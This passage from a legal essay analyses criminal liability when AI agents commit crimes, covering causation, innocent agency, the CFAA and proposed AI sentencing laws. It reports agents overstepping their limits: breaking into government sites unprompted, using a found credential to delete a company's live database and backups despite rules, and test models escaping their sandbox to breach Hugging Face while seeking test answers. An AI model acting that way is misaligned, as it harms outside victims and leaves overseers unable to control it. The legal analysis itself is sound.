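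Krook concludes that the user is not liable because he did not intend a crime. The agent is not a legal person, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the hired people are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. Krook calls the possibility that nobody is guilty a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Across five scenarios with four parties each, he finds one of the 20 parties clearly liable and nine not liable. This count overstates the gap because five of the 20 are the software itself.

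For crimes that require purpose or knowledge, Krook is right about the user. But for crimes that require only recklessness, it matters whether the user noticed the risk. A prosecutor could point out that "make me lots of money" puts no limits on the method. The defense could answer that people give stockbrokers similar instructions without expecting fraud.

Leah's case is plausible. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to. In one case the prompts had asked only for simple data retrieval.

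Leah didn't know about the break-in and had no reason to suspect it, so she had no guilty state of mind of any kind. Her defense is the same as the charity worker's. She does not need to argue that the agent acted autonomously, and that argument would not help her if she had known.

### When the user expected the method

Colin also wanted something lawful, and he would have been just as happy if the agent had found the price on a public page, so he did not act with purpose. Based on his agent's record, the chance of a break-in was about 40 percent, which is well short of practical certainty and probably short of the "high probability" that counts as knowledge of a fact. But he was reckless, because he was aware of the risk, it was substantial, and wanting to know a price is a poor reason to take it.

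If the agent had broken into private sites in 19 of its last 20 searches, Colin would know that it was going to do so again, and his preference for a lawful method would not matter under the Code.

Colin might have added "don't log in to anything" to his request. That would show that he had thought about the risk, which helps the prosecution, and that he had tried to reduce it, which helps him. How much it helps him depends on whether such instructions had worked before. If his agent had ignored the same instruction a week earlier, repeating it would barely count as a precaution. An instruction such as "get me the price and don't tell me how" would hurt him more than giving no instruction, because it suggests that he was avoiding learning what the agent did, as Victor did when he switched off his agent's log.

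### A criminal goal that led to a different crime

Bruno intended a crime, but not the one that destroyed the order records. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code covers results that differ from those a person had in mind, but only for offenses whose definition includes a result, such as death or the destruction of property.

The defendant's conduct must first be a cause of the result, in the sense that the result would not have happened without it. If the offense requires purpose or knowledge, the result must normally also be one that he intended or contemplated. Under section 2.03(2), an unintended result still counts in either of two situations:

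1. It differs only because it affected a different person or different property, or because the harm he had in mind would have been worse.
2. It involves the same kind of harm, and it is not "too remote or accidental" for a court to hold him responsible for it fairly.

Suppose a state makes it a crime to purposely destroy another person's data, and Bruno tells his agent to corrupt the photographs on a wholesaler's website. If the agent picks the wrong server and corrupts a florist's photographs, Bruno is still guilty because only the property is different. If it wipes the wholesaler's order records instead, he is probably guilty too, because the harm is of the same kind. If the damage also disables a fire alarm and a night guard dies as a result, Bruno did not purposely cause the death, because it is a different kind of harm. He could still face a homicide charge based on recklessness or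 negligence, for which a court would compare the death with the risk he was aware of or should have been aware of. Delaware has enacted this rule in a section of its code titled *Reckless or negligent causation; different result from that expected or overlooked*.

The case is harder if Bruno only wanted to copy a price list. The wholesaler would still have the list after it was copied, but loses records that are deleted. A jury could convict him of purposely destroying the records if it treated both acts as "harm to the wholesaler's data", but not if it compared them more closely. The Code does not specify how alike the two harms must be.

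Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, criticizes this part of the provision. In his example, a man aims at his victim's heart but hits a lung, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Nobody doubts that this is murder, yet a jury applying section 2.03 would have to decide whether the intended and actual deaths involve the same kind of harm. Robinson thinks the drafters mistakenly required the defendant to have a state of mind about how a result comes about. He would use the "too remote or accidental" test only to measure how strongly the conduct is connected to the result. In the classic example, a man shoots at a victim and misses, the victim runs away, and a falling piano kills him twenty blocks later, so the shooter is guilty of attempted murder but not murder.

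Robinson's approach would be simpler for agents. Users rarely know how an agent will carry out a task, so a user who orders the destruction of a database should not benefit from having imagined a different method. According to Robinson, confusion over the provision is one reason most states rejected it, so many courts would have to decide Bruno's case without it.

Some states that did adopt a version also consider whether the result depended on someone else's choice. New Jersey's statute, as Casemine reproduces it, excludes results too "dependent on another's volitional act". According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-215*, Hawaii deals separately with results of natural events and results of another's volitional conduct. Bruno's lawyer could argue that the agent chose to delete the records. But "another" in a criminal code normally means another person, and the Model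 Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement, which software does not make. The lawyer would do better to argue that the deletion was too remote or accidental. That argument is stronger when an agent passes work to other agents, which pass it on again, and Krook observes that the user's original instructions become more remote with each step.

### Why the agent is not an accomplice

Prosecutors often use complicity to convict the person behind a crime, since anyone who deliberately helps or encourages another person's crime is guilty of it too. Krook, who relies mostly on English law, writes that a user who orders a crime through an agent would be liable as an accessory. That label fits poorly, because an accessory must be involved in someone else's crime. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code makes people accountable for the conduct of "another person", and the Code's definition of a person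 covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. An agent is none of these, and no court has recognized software as having a guilty mind. Bruno was the only offender when his agent broke into the dealer site.

Conspiracy and solicitation do not fit either, since conspiracy requires agreeing with another person and solicitation requires asking another person to commit a crime. If the agent had refused, Bruno could still be guilty of an attempt, which the federal hacking statute also punishes.

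The distinction matters because accomplices are sometimes liable for crimes that went beyond the plan. Under the English rule as Krook describes it, a person is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. That rule came from a 1985 case, and the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. Some American states still hold accomplices liable for the natural and probable consequences of the crime they helped with, but the Model Penal Code does not. These rules developed for groups of people, so a prosecutor who wanted to use them against Bruno would have to persuade a court to treat his software as a member of the group.

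A simpler approach is to treat the agent as an instrument, so that Bruno committed the crime himself. Courts have long applied this idea to people who commit crimes through others. In *Saunders and Archer*, an Elizabethan case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, even though he had meant to kill his wife. She was not guilty, because she did not know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent. The judges held that Archer, who had advised Saunders to poison his wife, was not an accessory to the child's murder, because he had not advised that crime.

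Saunders was guilty because of his own state of mind, not his wife's. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Code, a person who causes an innocent person to do something criminal is accountable only if he acts "with the kind of culpability that is sufficient for the commission of the offense". The same condition should apply when software takes the innocent person's place. Bruno meets it for the break-in. Leah doesn't meet it, because, like Saunders's wife, she didn't know that what she handed over was harmful. Colin meets it only for offenses for which recklessness is enough.

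The same reasoning covers people whom an agent hires. Suppose Bruno's agent pays a student to collect a package containing the wholesaler's stolen laptop and tells her it is an ordinary delivery. She is an innocent agent, and Bruno is guilty if he planned the theft. Krook adds that a hired person with a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty through willful ignorance. If Leah's agent hired the student, neither Leah nor the student would be guilty, which is the gap Krook describes.

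The federal provision 18 U.S.C. 2(b) fits software better. A person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself, and the text requires willfulness but doesn't require the intermediary to be a person. Utah's statute on intentionally prompting AI to commit an offense likewise depends on what the user meant to happen.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, now 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the federal statute most relevant to agents that enter other people's systems. The two provisions that matter most here are section 1030(a)(2), which punishes people who obtain information, and section 1030(a)(5), which punishes people who cause damage. Both apply to a "protected computer", a term that includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce and therefore almost anything connected to the internet.

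| Clause | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional, without authorization or exceeding it | No damage required | 1 year, or 5 if for commercial advantage |
| (a)(5)(A) | No unauthorized access required, but the person must knowingly send a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years if the harm is serious |
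| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional, without authorization | Reckless | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional, without authorization | None required, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury and a threat to public health. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and loss includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding and of restoring data.

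Leah is not guilty under any of these clauses. All but one require unauthorized access, and she did not intend the access. The other requires intentional damage.

Colin is probably not guilty either. He was reckless about whether his agent would break in, but the Act punishes recklessness only when it concerns damage, and only if the defendant intentionally gained unauthorized access. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the clause on obtaining information. The Senate committee explained in its report that it wanted to focus prosecutions on people who show "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". If Colin's agent had broken in nearly every time, a jury could infer that he wanted it to, but with two break-ins in five searches that inference would be weak. A state law that punishes reckless access would be a better basis for charging him.

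Bruno is guilty of obtaining information by intentional unauthorized access, and since he did it to help his business, he faces up to five years in prison. The government would struggle to prove that he intentionally damaged the wholesaler's system by deleting records. If he realized that an agent running in someone else's system might delete things, he is guilty of causing reckless damage. If that never occurred to him, he is still guilty under the last clause, as long as the wholesaler suffered a loss. Congress has largely solved the problem that section 2.03 leaves open by making a person who intentionally breaks in criminally responsible for the resulting damage, whatever he expected.

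The best precedent for a program that did more than its author wanted is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to show how weak its security was. He had tried to limit how often the program copied itself but misjudged the rate, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. Congress later rewrote the damage provision into its present three parts. Morris would have been in Leah's position if he had written a program to count the computers on his own network and it had spread beyond that network by mistake.

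### The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the customers' live data, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards wrote an account of the ones it had broken.

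Nobody at PocketOS seems to have committed a crime, and the company was the main victim. The person who gave the agent its task did not intend any damage, so clause (a)(5)(A) does not apply. The other damage clauses require intentional unauthorized access, and the storage was the company's own.

Brinsa, a consultant, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. That difference also matters in hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain the information he misused. A rule about how to behave inside a system is therefore different from a limit on who may enter it. But being able to get into a system does not prove permission to enter,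 just as a person who finds a house key may not be free to go in.

Suppose PocketOS had hired Nina, a freelancer, and allowed her to use only the test copy, and her agent had found the same key and deleted the same data. The access would be unauthorized, because she had no right to enter the live system. She would still not be guilty under the Act if she had given the agent an ordinary task and hadn't expected this. But if she had told it to "use any password you can find, including ones we're not supposed to have", a jury could find that she intended the unauthorized access. She would then be guilty under the last clause even if she hadn't wanted the data deleted, and guilty of reckless damage if she had been aware of the risk to the live data.

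The safety rules could count for or against a user, because they show that someone thought the agent might do harm and tried to prevent it. Where recklessness is enough, a jury would also want to know why the agent could access the key.

### Models under test that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The escaped models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no evidence of changes to its public models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had hacked into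 three organizations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. In September, Nolan's (2026) *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* described research that found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, among others.

Here the company itself is the user. A prosecutor would need to show that someone at the company had the required state of mind, because American law generally holds a corporation criminally liable through its employees. If nobody there intended a model to enter an outside system, the company is in the same position as Leah or Colin.

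A company that sends a model to attack its own practice target has authorized the access, so it has no criminal intent to transfer to a real victim if the model attacks one. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's test concerned hacking, and compare the company to someone who shoots at one person and kills another, which is murder. But the shooter intended a death, which is the harm that the law of murder prohibits.

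In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report published on September 24, Tucker (2026) interviewed former prosecutors who disagreed about the possible legal consequences of the hacks. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended them. Even if an agent did something intentionally, he said, it would be hard to attribute that to the company. Michael Zweiback, former head of the cybercrime section of the U.S. attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then caused substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thought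 the law could develop in several ways.

Raj's view fits the text of the hacking statute better than Zweiback's. Zweiback did not name a statute, and reckless testing would not be enough under section 1030, where recklessness matters only after intentional unauthorized access. His view would be more persuasive if an agent had killed someone, because many homicide laws punish recklessness. So would a comparison by Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who said a tiger's owner is responsible for not locking its cage because he knew what the tiger could do. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller for roughly that reason after her dogs killed a neighbor, but she was charged with murder, not unauthorized access.

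Federal officials did not sound eager to prosecute. FBI Director Kash Patel called the issue "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing, but suggested that the bureau would pursue people who created models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that." The FBI had announced no investigation. Read literally, Patel's standard covers none of the three shop owners, because none created a model. The law is broader, since Bruno committed a hacking crime with an agent that someone else had built for lawful purposes.

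Nobody had filed criminal charges by October 13, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. The official action has come mostly from regulators and states using civil powers:

- On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection laws. Alabama had already joined a coalition letter demanding that the company stop the tests until it could run them safely.
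- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as reported in Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On October 14 it demanded documents about safety incidents from the two companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).
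- On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. He accuses it of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing the state's investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If true, the allegations are strong evidence that people at the company were aware of a risk, much as some thirty incidents with Knoller's dogs were evidence against her, but they would not prove intentional access. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to operators of AI agents.

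FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts that the agents departed from their instructions. He said in September that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. If a log did show an instruction to enter an outside system, whoever gave it would be in Bruno's position. The companies describe the intrusions as unexpected results of testing. The logs are better evidence than Ferguson's account or the companies'.

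### The user who finds out and does nothing

Suppose Leah reads her agent's log the next morning and learns of the break-in. She also sees that the agent is still logged in to the dealer site and downloading new prices every hour. Her discovery does not make the break-in intentional, just as Sam's approval of a transcript did not make the recording intentional. But if she now lets the downloads continue, the later ones may be intentional.

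If Leah types "good, now get the prices for the helmets too", she has ordered unauthorized access and is as guilty as Bruno. If she only closes the log and goes to work, she has done nothing new, and she may have had no legal duty to step in. Prosecutors could avoid that problem by arguing that she is still acting. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), an English motorist drove onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then delayed moving the car. The court upheld his conviction for assault because his act continued while the car was on the foot, and he came to intend it during that time. Leah's agent is likewise still carrying out the task she gave it, and she can end it with a click.

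A prosecutor could also argue that she had a duty to stop the agent because she had set it going. In 1999 two people accidentally started a fire in a warehouse in Worcester, Massachusetts, and left without reporting it. Six firefighters died. The state's highest court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead in *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), because someone who creates a risk to other people's lives has a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce it. That duty would apply to an agent interfering with hospital equipment, but it is harder to extend to one reading a price list.

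Krook discusses a related English rule that a person with the power to control an offender may take part in the crime by failing to use that power. The case he cites involves a car passenger, and he doubts that the rule covers AI developers, who are not present when a user types a prompt. The user with a stop button is much more like the passenger. But the rule makes the passenger a party to the driver's crime, so it has the same difficulty as other forms of complicity when the driver is software.

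In practice, few users do nothing at all. They approve a step, answer a question from the agent or renew its access when a login expires. Any of these could be the voluntary act that a prosecutor needs, and by then the user knows what she is helping the agent do. The same would be true of an employee who noticed a model entering an outside system and extended the test to see what it would do. The user in Krook's pyramid scheme example has the weakest defense, because once he has seen the scheme, he can hardly say that he did not intend another week of meetings and fees.

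Leah also has the price list. The hacking statute punishes obtaining information, but it generally doesn't punish keeping it, except for national security secrets. She might be guilty of receiving stolen property, which under section 223.6 of the Model Penal Code includes keeping another person's property while believing that it has probably been stolen. But that section covers only movable property, which may not include a digital file. It is also unclear whether anyone stole the list, because theft requires a purpose to deprive the owner and nobody in Leah's case had one.

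The federal law on trade secrets avoids that difficulty. Under 18 U.S.C. 1832, it is a crime to possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen or "obtained" without authorization, so the prosecution does not have to identify a thief. It would have to prove that the price list was a trade secret, that Leah knew how her agent had got it, that she intended to use it to benefit someone other than its owner, and that she knew or intended that doing so would hurt the wholesaler. She has committed no crime if she deletes the list that morning, but if she uses it to undercut the wholesaler's other customers, she risks up to ten years in prison, even though she never asked her agent to steal it.

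## Laws that punish the use of AI itself

For most crimes, a user's knowledge that her software contains AI is only evidence of something else. Helen was an exception because she certified that she had used no AI. Since 2024, Utah has enacted two laws that make the use of AI part of the case against a defendant, and lawmakers and prosecutors elsewhere have proposed harsher ones. Someone who did not know a product contained AI may have a defense on that point alone, but whether it succeeds depends on the wording of each measure.

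Suppose Walter emails eight former neighbors and offers each a week in a lakeside cabin he does not own. Each sends a $1,000 deposit, which he keeps. His mail program automatically suggests ways to finish his sentences. When he types "The cabin sleeps", the words "six and is a short walk from the water" appear in gray, and he presses a key to accept them. He accepts about a dozen such suggestions. The feature arrived in an update, and he thinks it is the autocorrect he has had for years.

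Walter is guilty of fraud whoever chose the words, because he knew he had no cabin to rent. But a court may be able to punish him more heavily for AI help he did not know he was getting.

### Utah's aggravating factor

Utah's sentencing law treats Walter better than most of the other measures would. Under section 76-3-203.18, which took effect on July 1, 2024, a sentencing judge or the state's parole board may consider the use of AI as an aggravating factor, a fact that counts toward a heavier sentence. The factor applies if the defendant committed or facilitated the crime "with the intentional or knowing use and material assistance" of an AI system, according to the Utah Legislature's *Information Technology Act Amendments* (2024). The section is still in the 2026 edition of the state's code.

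The definition of AI does not exclude Walter's case. It covers any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A mail program that completes sentences meets this definition because it predicts and recommends the next words. A spam filter or a navigation app would probably count too.

The requirement of "material assistance" is more useful to Walter. It means significant or essential support, information, tools or other means that facilitate the planning, commission or concealment of a crime. A dozen suggestions that saved him a minute of typing are hardly significant. The program's help might be significant if it had written whole emails, including the details that persuaded a doubtful neighbor to pay.

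He can also deny "intentional or knowing use". A prosecutor could reply that Walter knowingly used his mail program, which was in fact an AI system. But in ordinary English, a person who knowingly uses counterfeit money knows it is counterfeit. The U.S. Supreme Court read a similar phrase this way in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). Federal law adds two years to the sentence of a person who, during certain other crimes, "knowingly" uses "a means of identification of another person". Ignacio Flores-Figueroa had given his employer false identity cards with his own name and other people's numbers. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. The decision does not bind Utah's courts on the meaning of a Utah statute, but it is especially relevant to Walter's case because it also concerned an extra penalty for someone who had committed another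 crime.

If the law requires knowledge that the software is AI, avoiding that knowledge is legally risky. Alice refused to check whether her plug-in used AI. She was not willfully blind to a false figure, but a judge who applied the willful blindness doctrine to Utah's aggravating factor could find that she knowingly used AI.

### The bill Utah first considered

Senator Wayne Harper's original bill was much harsher. The January 2024 version of the Utah Legislature's *Information Technology Act Amendments* (2024) would have raised the penalty for certain crimes if the defendant committed them "with the use of an artificial intelligence system". These included fraud, computer crimes, identity fraud, threats against schools and criminal defamation. The bill did not require that the defendant know about the AI or that the AI's help be material.

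The bill would have moved each class of misdemeanor up one grade, so the most serious class would have become a felony. Second- and third-degree felonies would have kept their grade but carried a fine of at least $1,000 and a minimum prison term. In Utah, a communications fraud worth $8,000 is a second-degree felony, which normally carries one to fifteen years in prison. The bill would have raised Walter's minimum to two years, although the judge could have suspended the sentence.

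The bill defined an AI system as software capable of tasks that typically require human intelligence, and gave speech recognition as an example. Under that definition, a teenager who dictated a threat against a school to his phone would have used AI to commit the crime, while a friend who typed the same threat might not have used AI.

The original bill would have required the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, to find that the defendant used AI, and the prosecutor to give notice in the charge. The legislature dropped both protections when it replaced the fixed increases with a factor that a judge may ignore. The enacted law is still better for Walter, who no longer faces a higher minimum and can argue that he did not know.

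### Crimes committed "with the aid of" generative AI

Utah's other law, section 76-2-107, took effect on May 1, 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a person may be guilty of an offense in either of two situations:

1. He commits the offense with the aid of generative AI.
2. He "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense".

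StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) described the law as a way to hold users responsible. The first clause does not seem to close any loophole, because a person who commits fraud with the aid of AI would be just as guilty without this section. The section adds no penalty, so Walter gains nothing by showing that he did not know about the AI.

The section may not even apply to Walter. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) originally defined generative AI as a system that was trained on data, interacted with a person through text, audio or visual communication, and produced unscripted, humanlike output with limited or no human oversight. A mail program that finishes sentences arguably met that definition, although Walter could say that he oversaw every suggestion. Since May 2025 the section has used a narrower definition, from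 the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer", and completing someone's sentence is not conversation.

A prosecutor could try to get around this by treating the whole mail program as the system. The Utah Code's *General Provisions* (2024) defines AI technology to include any application or other product that "uses or incorporates" AI. If Walter's program also had a chat window, the prosecutor could argue that the product was designed for conversation, even if Walter never opened the window. That argument seems weak, since the chat window gave him no aid.

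The second clause matters more to users of agents. Its meaning depends on whether "intentionally" applies to "otherwise causes" as well as to "prompts". If it applies only to "prompts", a user might be guilty when her agent does something criminal that she never wanted. Leah, for example, asked for a wholesale price, and in a loose sense she caused her agent to break into a dealer site.

The better reading is that "intentionally" governs both verbs. The verbs share an object, and the word "otherwise" implies that prompting is one way of causing. It would also be strange to require intention of someone who tells an AI system to commit a crime, but not of someone who brings the crime about less directly. A defendant in many states could also argue that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in her favor, but Utah has abolished the rule of strict construction for its criminal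 code.

Even on the harsher reading, Leah should not be guilty. The clause refers to committing "the offense", which includes its mental state. Software cannot supply that mental state, so a court would have to look for it in the user. The section also appears in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally* (2024), next to a similar section on drones and a few sections after the rule that offenses require a culpable mental state. Nothing in the section suggests that the legislature wanted to suspend that rule for AI.

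### When a law does not mention a mental state

Harper's original bill did not specify what the defendant had to know, and neither do most of the federal proposals. When a statute omits this requirement, American judges usually presume that the legislature meant to require a guilty state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* has a similar default rule.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned Harold Staples, whose rifle contained parts that allowed it to fire automatically. He said it had never done so for him. The statute on unregistered machine guns named no mental state and carried up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. It stressed that many Americans own guns lawfully, and that the severe penalty made it less likely that Congress had meant to punish people who did not know what they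 had.

The Court went further in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), even though the statute's grammar favored the prosecution. Congress had made it a crime to "knowingly" ship certain sexually explicit material if its production involved a minor. Read naturally, "knowingly" covered only the shipping, so a courier who delivered a sealed box could have been guilty. The Court also required knowledge of the performers' ages, explaining that the presumption applies to each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal.

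That reasoning would protect an ordinary user if a legislature banned some kind of AI software and the software turned up inside her word processor. It helps Walter much less, because he was cheating his neighbors, so his conduct was not otherwise innocent.

*Dean v. United States* (2009) shows the difficulty. Dean's gun went off while he was robbing a bank, and nobody was hurt. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for using or carrying a gun in a violent crime, and ten "if the firearm is discharged". Dean said the shot was an accident. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven justices, held that the ten-year minimum applied even to an accidental discharge. Congress had written the provision in the passive voice, which focuses on an event and not on anyone's intention. It had also included an intent to intimidate in the definition of "brandished", which carries a seven-year minimum.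 Roberts added that the law often punishes people for unintended consequences of their unlawful acts.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that the presumption of a mental state should also apply to provisions that increase a sentence. If he was right, Walter could use it too. But lower courts have mostly disagreed. Bryan Burwell carried an AK-47 in a bank robbery, and it turned out to be capable of automatic fire, which raised his minimum sentence to thirty years. In *United States v. Burwell* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government did not have to prove he knew this. Unlike Staples, who was innocent unless he knew what his gun could do, Burwell was guilty of robbery either way. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he thought the presumption should protect both men.

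### The federal bill on fraud with AI

On November 25, 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, H.R. 6306 (U.S. Congress, 2025), which the House referred to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would set separate penalties for several federal crimes if the defendant committed them "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". It uses the 2020 federal definition of AI that Utah's lawmakers followed closely. Any assistance seems to be enough, so Walter's emails would qualify because the program supplied some of the words.

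The bill's official purpose is to increase penalties. It would not raise the maximum prison term for any of these crimes:

| Crime | Present maximum | Maximum with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years, $250,000 | 20 years, $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years, $1 million | 30 years, $2 million |
| Money laundering | 20 years, $500,000 or twice the funds involved | 20 years, $1 million or three times the funds involved |
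| Money laundering in an undercover sting | 20 years, $250,000 | No change |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years, $250,000 | 3 years, $1 million |

Even the higher fines would make less difference than they seem to. Federal judges can already fine a defendant twice the gain or loss from his crime, so the bill's $1 million maximum would raise the limit only for wire and mail frauds of less than $500,000. Walter's is one of them, but a judge is unlikely to fine a man $1 million over $8,000 in deposits.

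The bill's drafting could also give some defendants a reason to prove that they used AI. Mail or wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to 30 years in prison, and the bill would raise the maximum fine for it to $2 million whether or not the defendant used AI. The new provision on AI comes directly afterward and sets a limit of 20 years and $1 million. A defendant who used AI to defraud a bank could argue that this provision governs his case and lowers his maximum. Courts would probably reject the argument because it defeats the purpose of the bill.

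Walter's best argument under H.R. 6306 is that the presumption protects him. The wording is against him, because the new sentence on wire fraud begins "If the violation is committed with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The same passive construction counted against Dean, and like Dean, Walter was already committing a crime. *Flores-Figueroa* is less useful here than in Utah, because the new sentence lacks the word "knowingly", which the identity theft statute contained.

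A gunshot still differs from a suggested phrase, because a robber who brings a loaded gun creates an obvious risk that it will go off, and he can avoid the longer sentence by leaving it at home. Walter cannot avoid AI that he does not know about, so a higher fine cannot deter him from using it. The best reply is that AI may make a fraud more convincing whether or not the fraudster notices it, and his victims lose the same money. That reply would be stronger if the bill required the assistance to be material, as Utah's law does. As the bill is worded, a court would probably follow *Dean*, and Walter would face the higher maximum despite his ignorance.

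### What the jury would have to find

Walter would at least be entitled to have a jury decide whether AI assisted him. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, apart from a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. The case arose after Charles Apprendi fired shots into a Black family's home and pleaded guilty to a firearms offense with a ten-year maximum. A judge found it more likely than not that he had acted from racial bias, and sentenced him to twelve years under a hate crime law.

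The Court extended the rule to criminal fines in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012). A gas company had stored mercury in Rhode Island without a permit, and the law allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day. The jury convicted the company without deciding how many days the violation had lasted. The trial judge counted 762 days, for a maximum of $38.1 million, but the Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided the number. Since H.R. 6306 would mostly raise fines, defendants would have the same right to have a jury decide whether AI was used.

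The prosecutor would have to prove that some of the words in Walter's emails came from the mail program. The emails would not show this, and unless the program kept a record of accepted suggestions, the best witness might be Walter. But *Apprendi* concerns who decides a fact and how certain they must be, and does not require that the defendant knew it. In *Burwell*, the government had to prove to the jury that the gun was automatic, but not that the robber knew it was.

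Utah's aggravating factor does not trigger the right to a jury because it does not raise the maximum sentence. A judge can find at the sentencing hearing that Walter knowingly used AI. So Utah gives him a better defense than H.R. 6306 would, but he has to present it to a judge instead of a jury.

### Michigan's eight-year sentence

The most severe proposal is the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025), which would create three felonies. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it on June 24, 2025, and the House sent it to its Judiciary Committee. The possession felony would apply to a person who has, builds, deploys or alters an AI system and intends to use it "to commit another crime". The sentence would be eight years, with no parole, probation or suspension, and would run after any sentence for a related crime.

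The other crime does not have to be serious. In Michigan, obtaining $8,000 by false pretenses carries up to five years in prison, so a person who planned Walter's fraud with a chatbot could serve longer for having the chatbot than for the fraud. The state spent about $46,200 per prisoner in 2024, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025). At that rate, an eight-year sentence would cost about $370,000.

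Walter can answer the possession charge by pointing to the bill's exclusion for "AI-adjacent technologies". These include search engines, plug-ins and generative programs that are not independent enough of the user to obscure who acted, who wrote the text or what anyone intended. A feature that only suggests words, and inserts them when he presses a key, probably falls within that exclusion, but an agent that wrote to the neighbors by itself would not. Many mail programs now contain both kinds of feature, and the bill does not specify whether the "system" is the feature or the whole program.

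If the program did count as an AI system, Walter could say that he did not know it was one. The prosecutor would reply that the text requires only an intent to use the program for fraud, which Walter had. *Staples* helps Walter more here than it would under the federal bill. Owning a mail program while planning a fraud is not normally a crime, since an attempt requires more than a plan. Under the Michigan bill, the presence of AI would make it a felony. A court would therefore have good reason to require that he knew about the AI.

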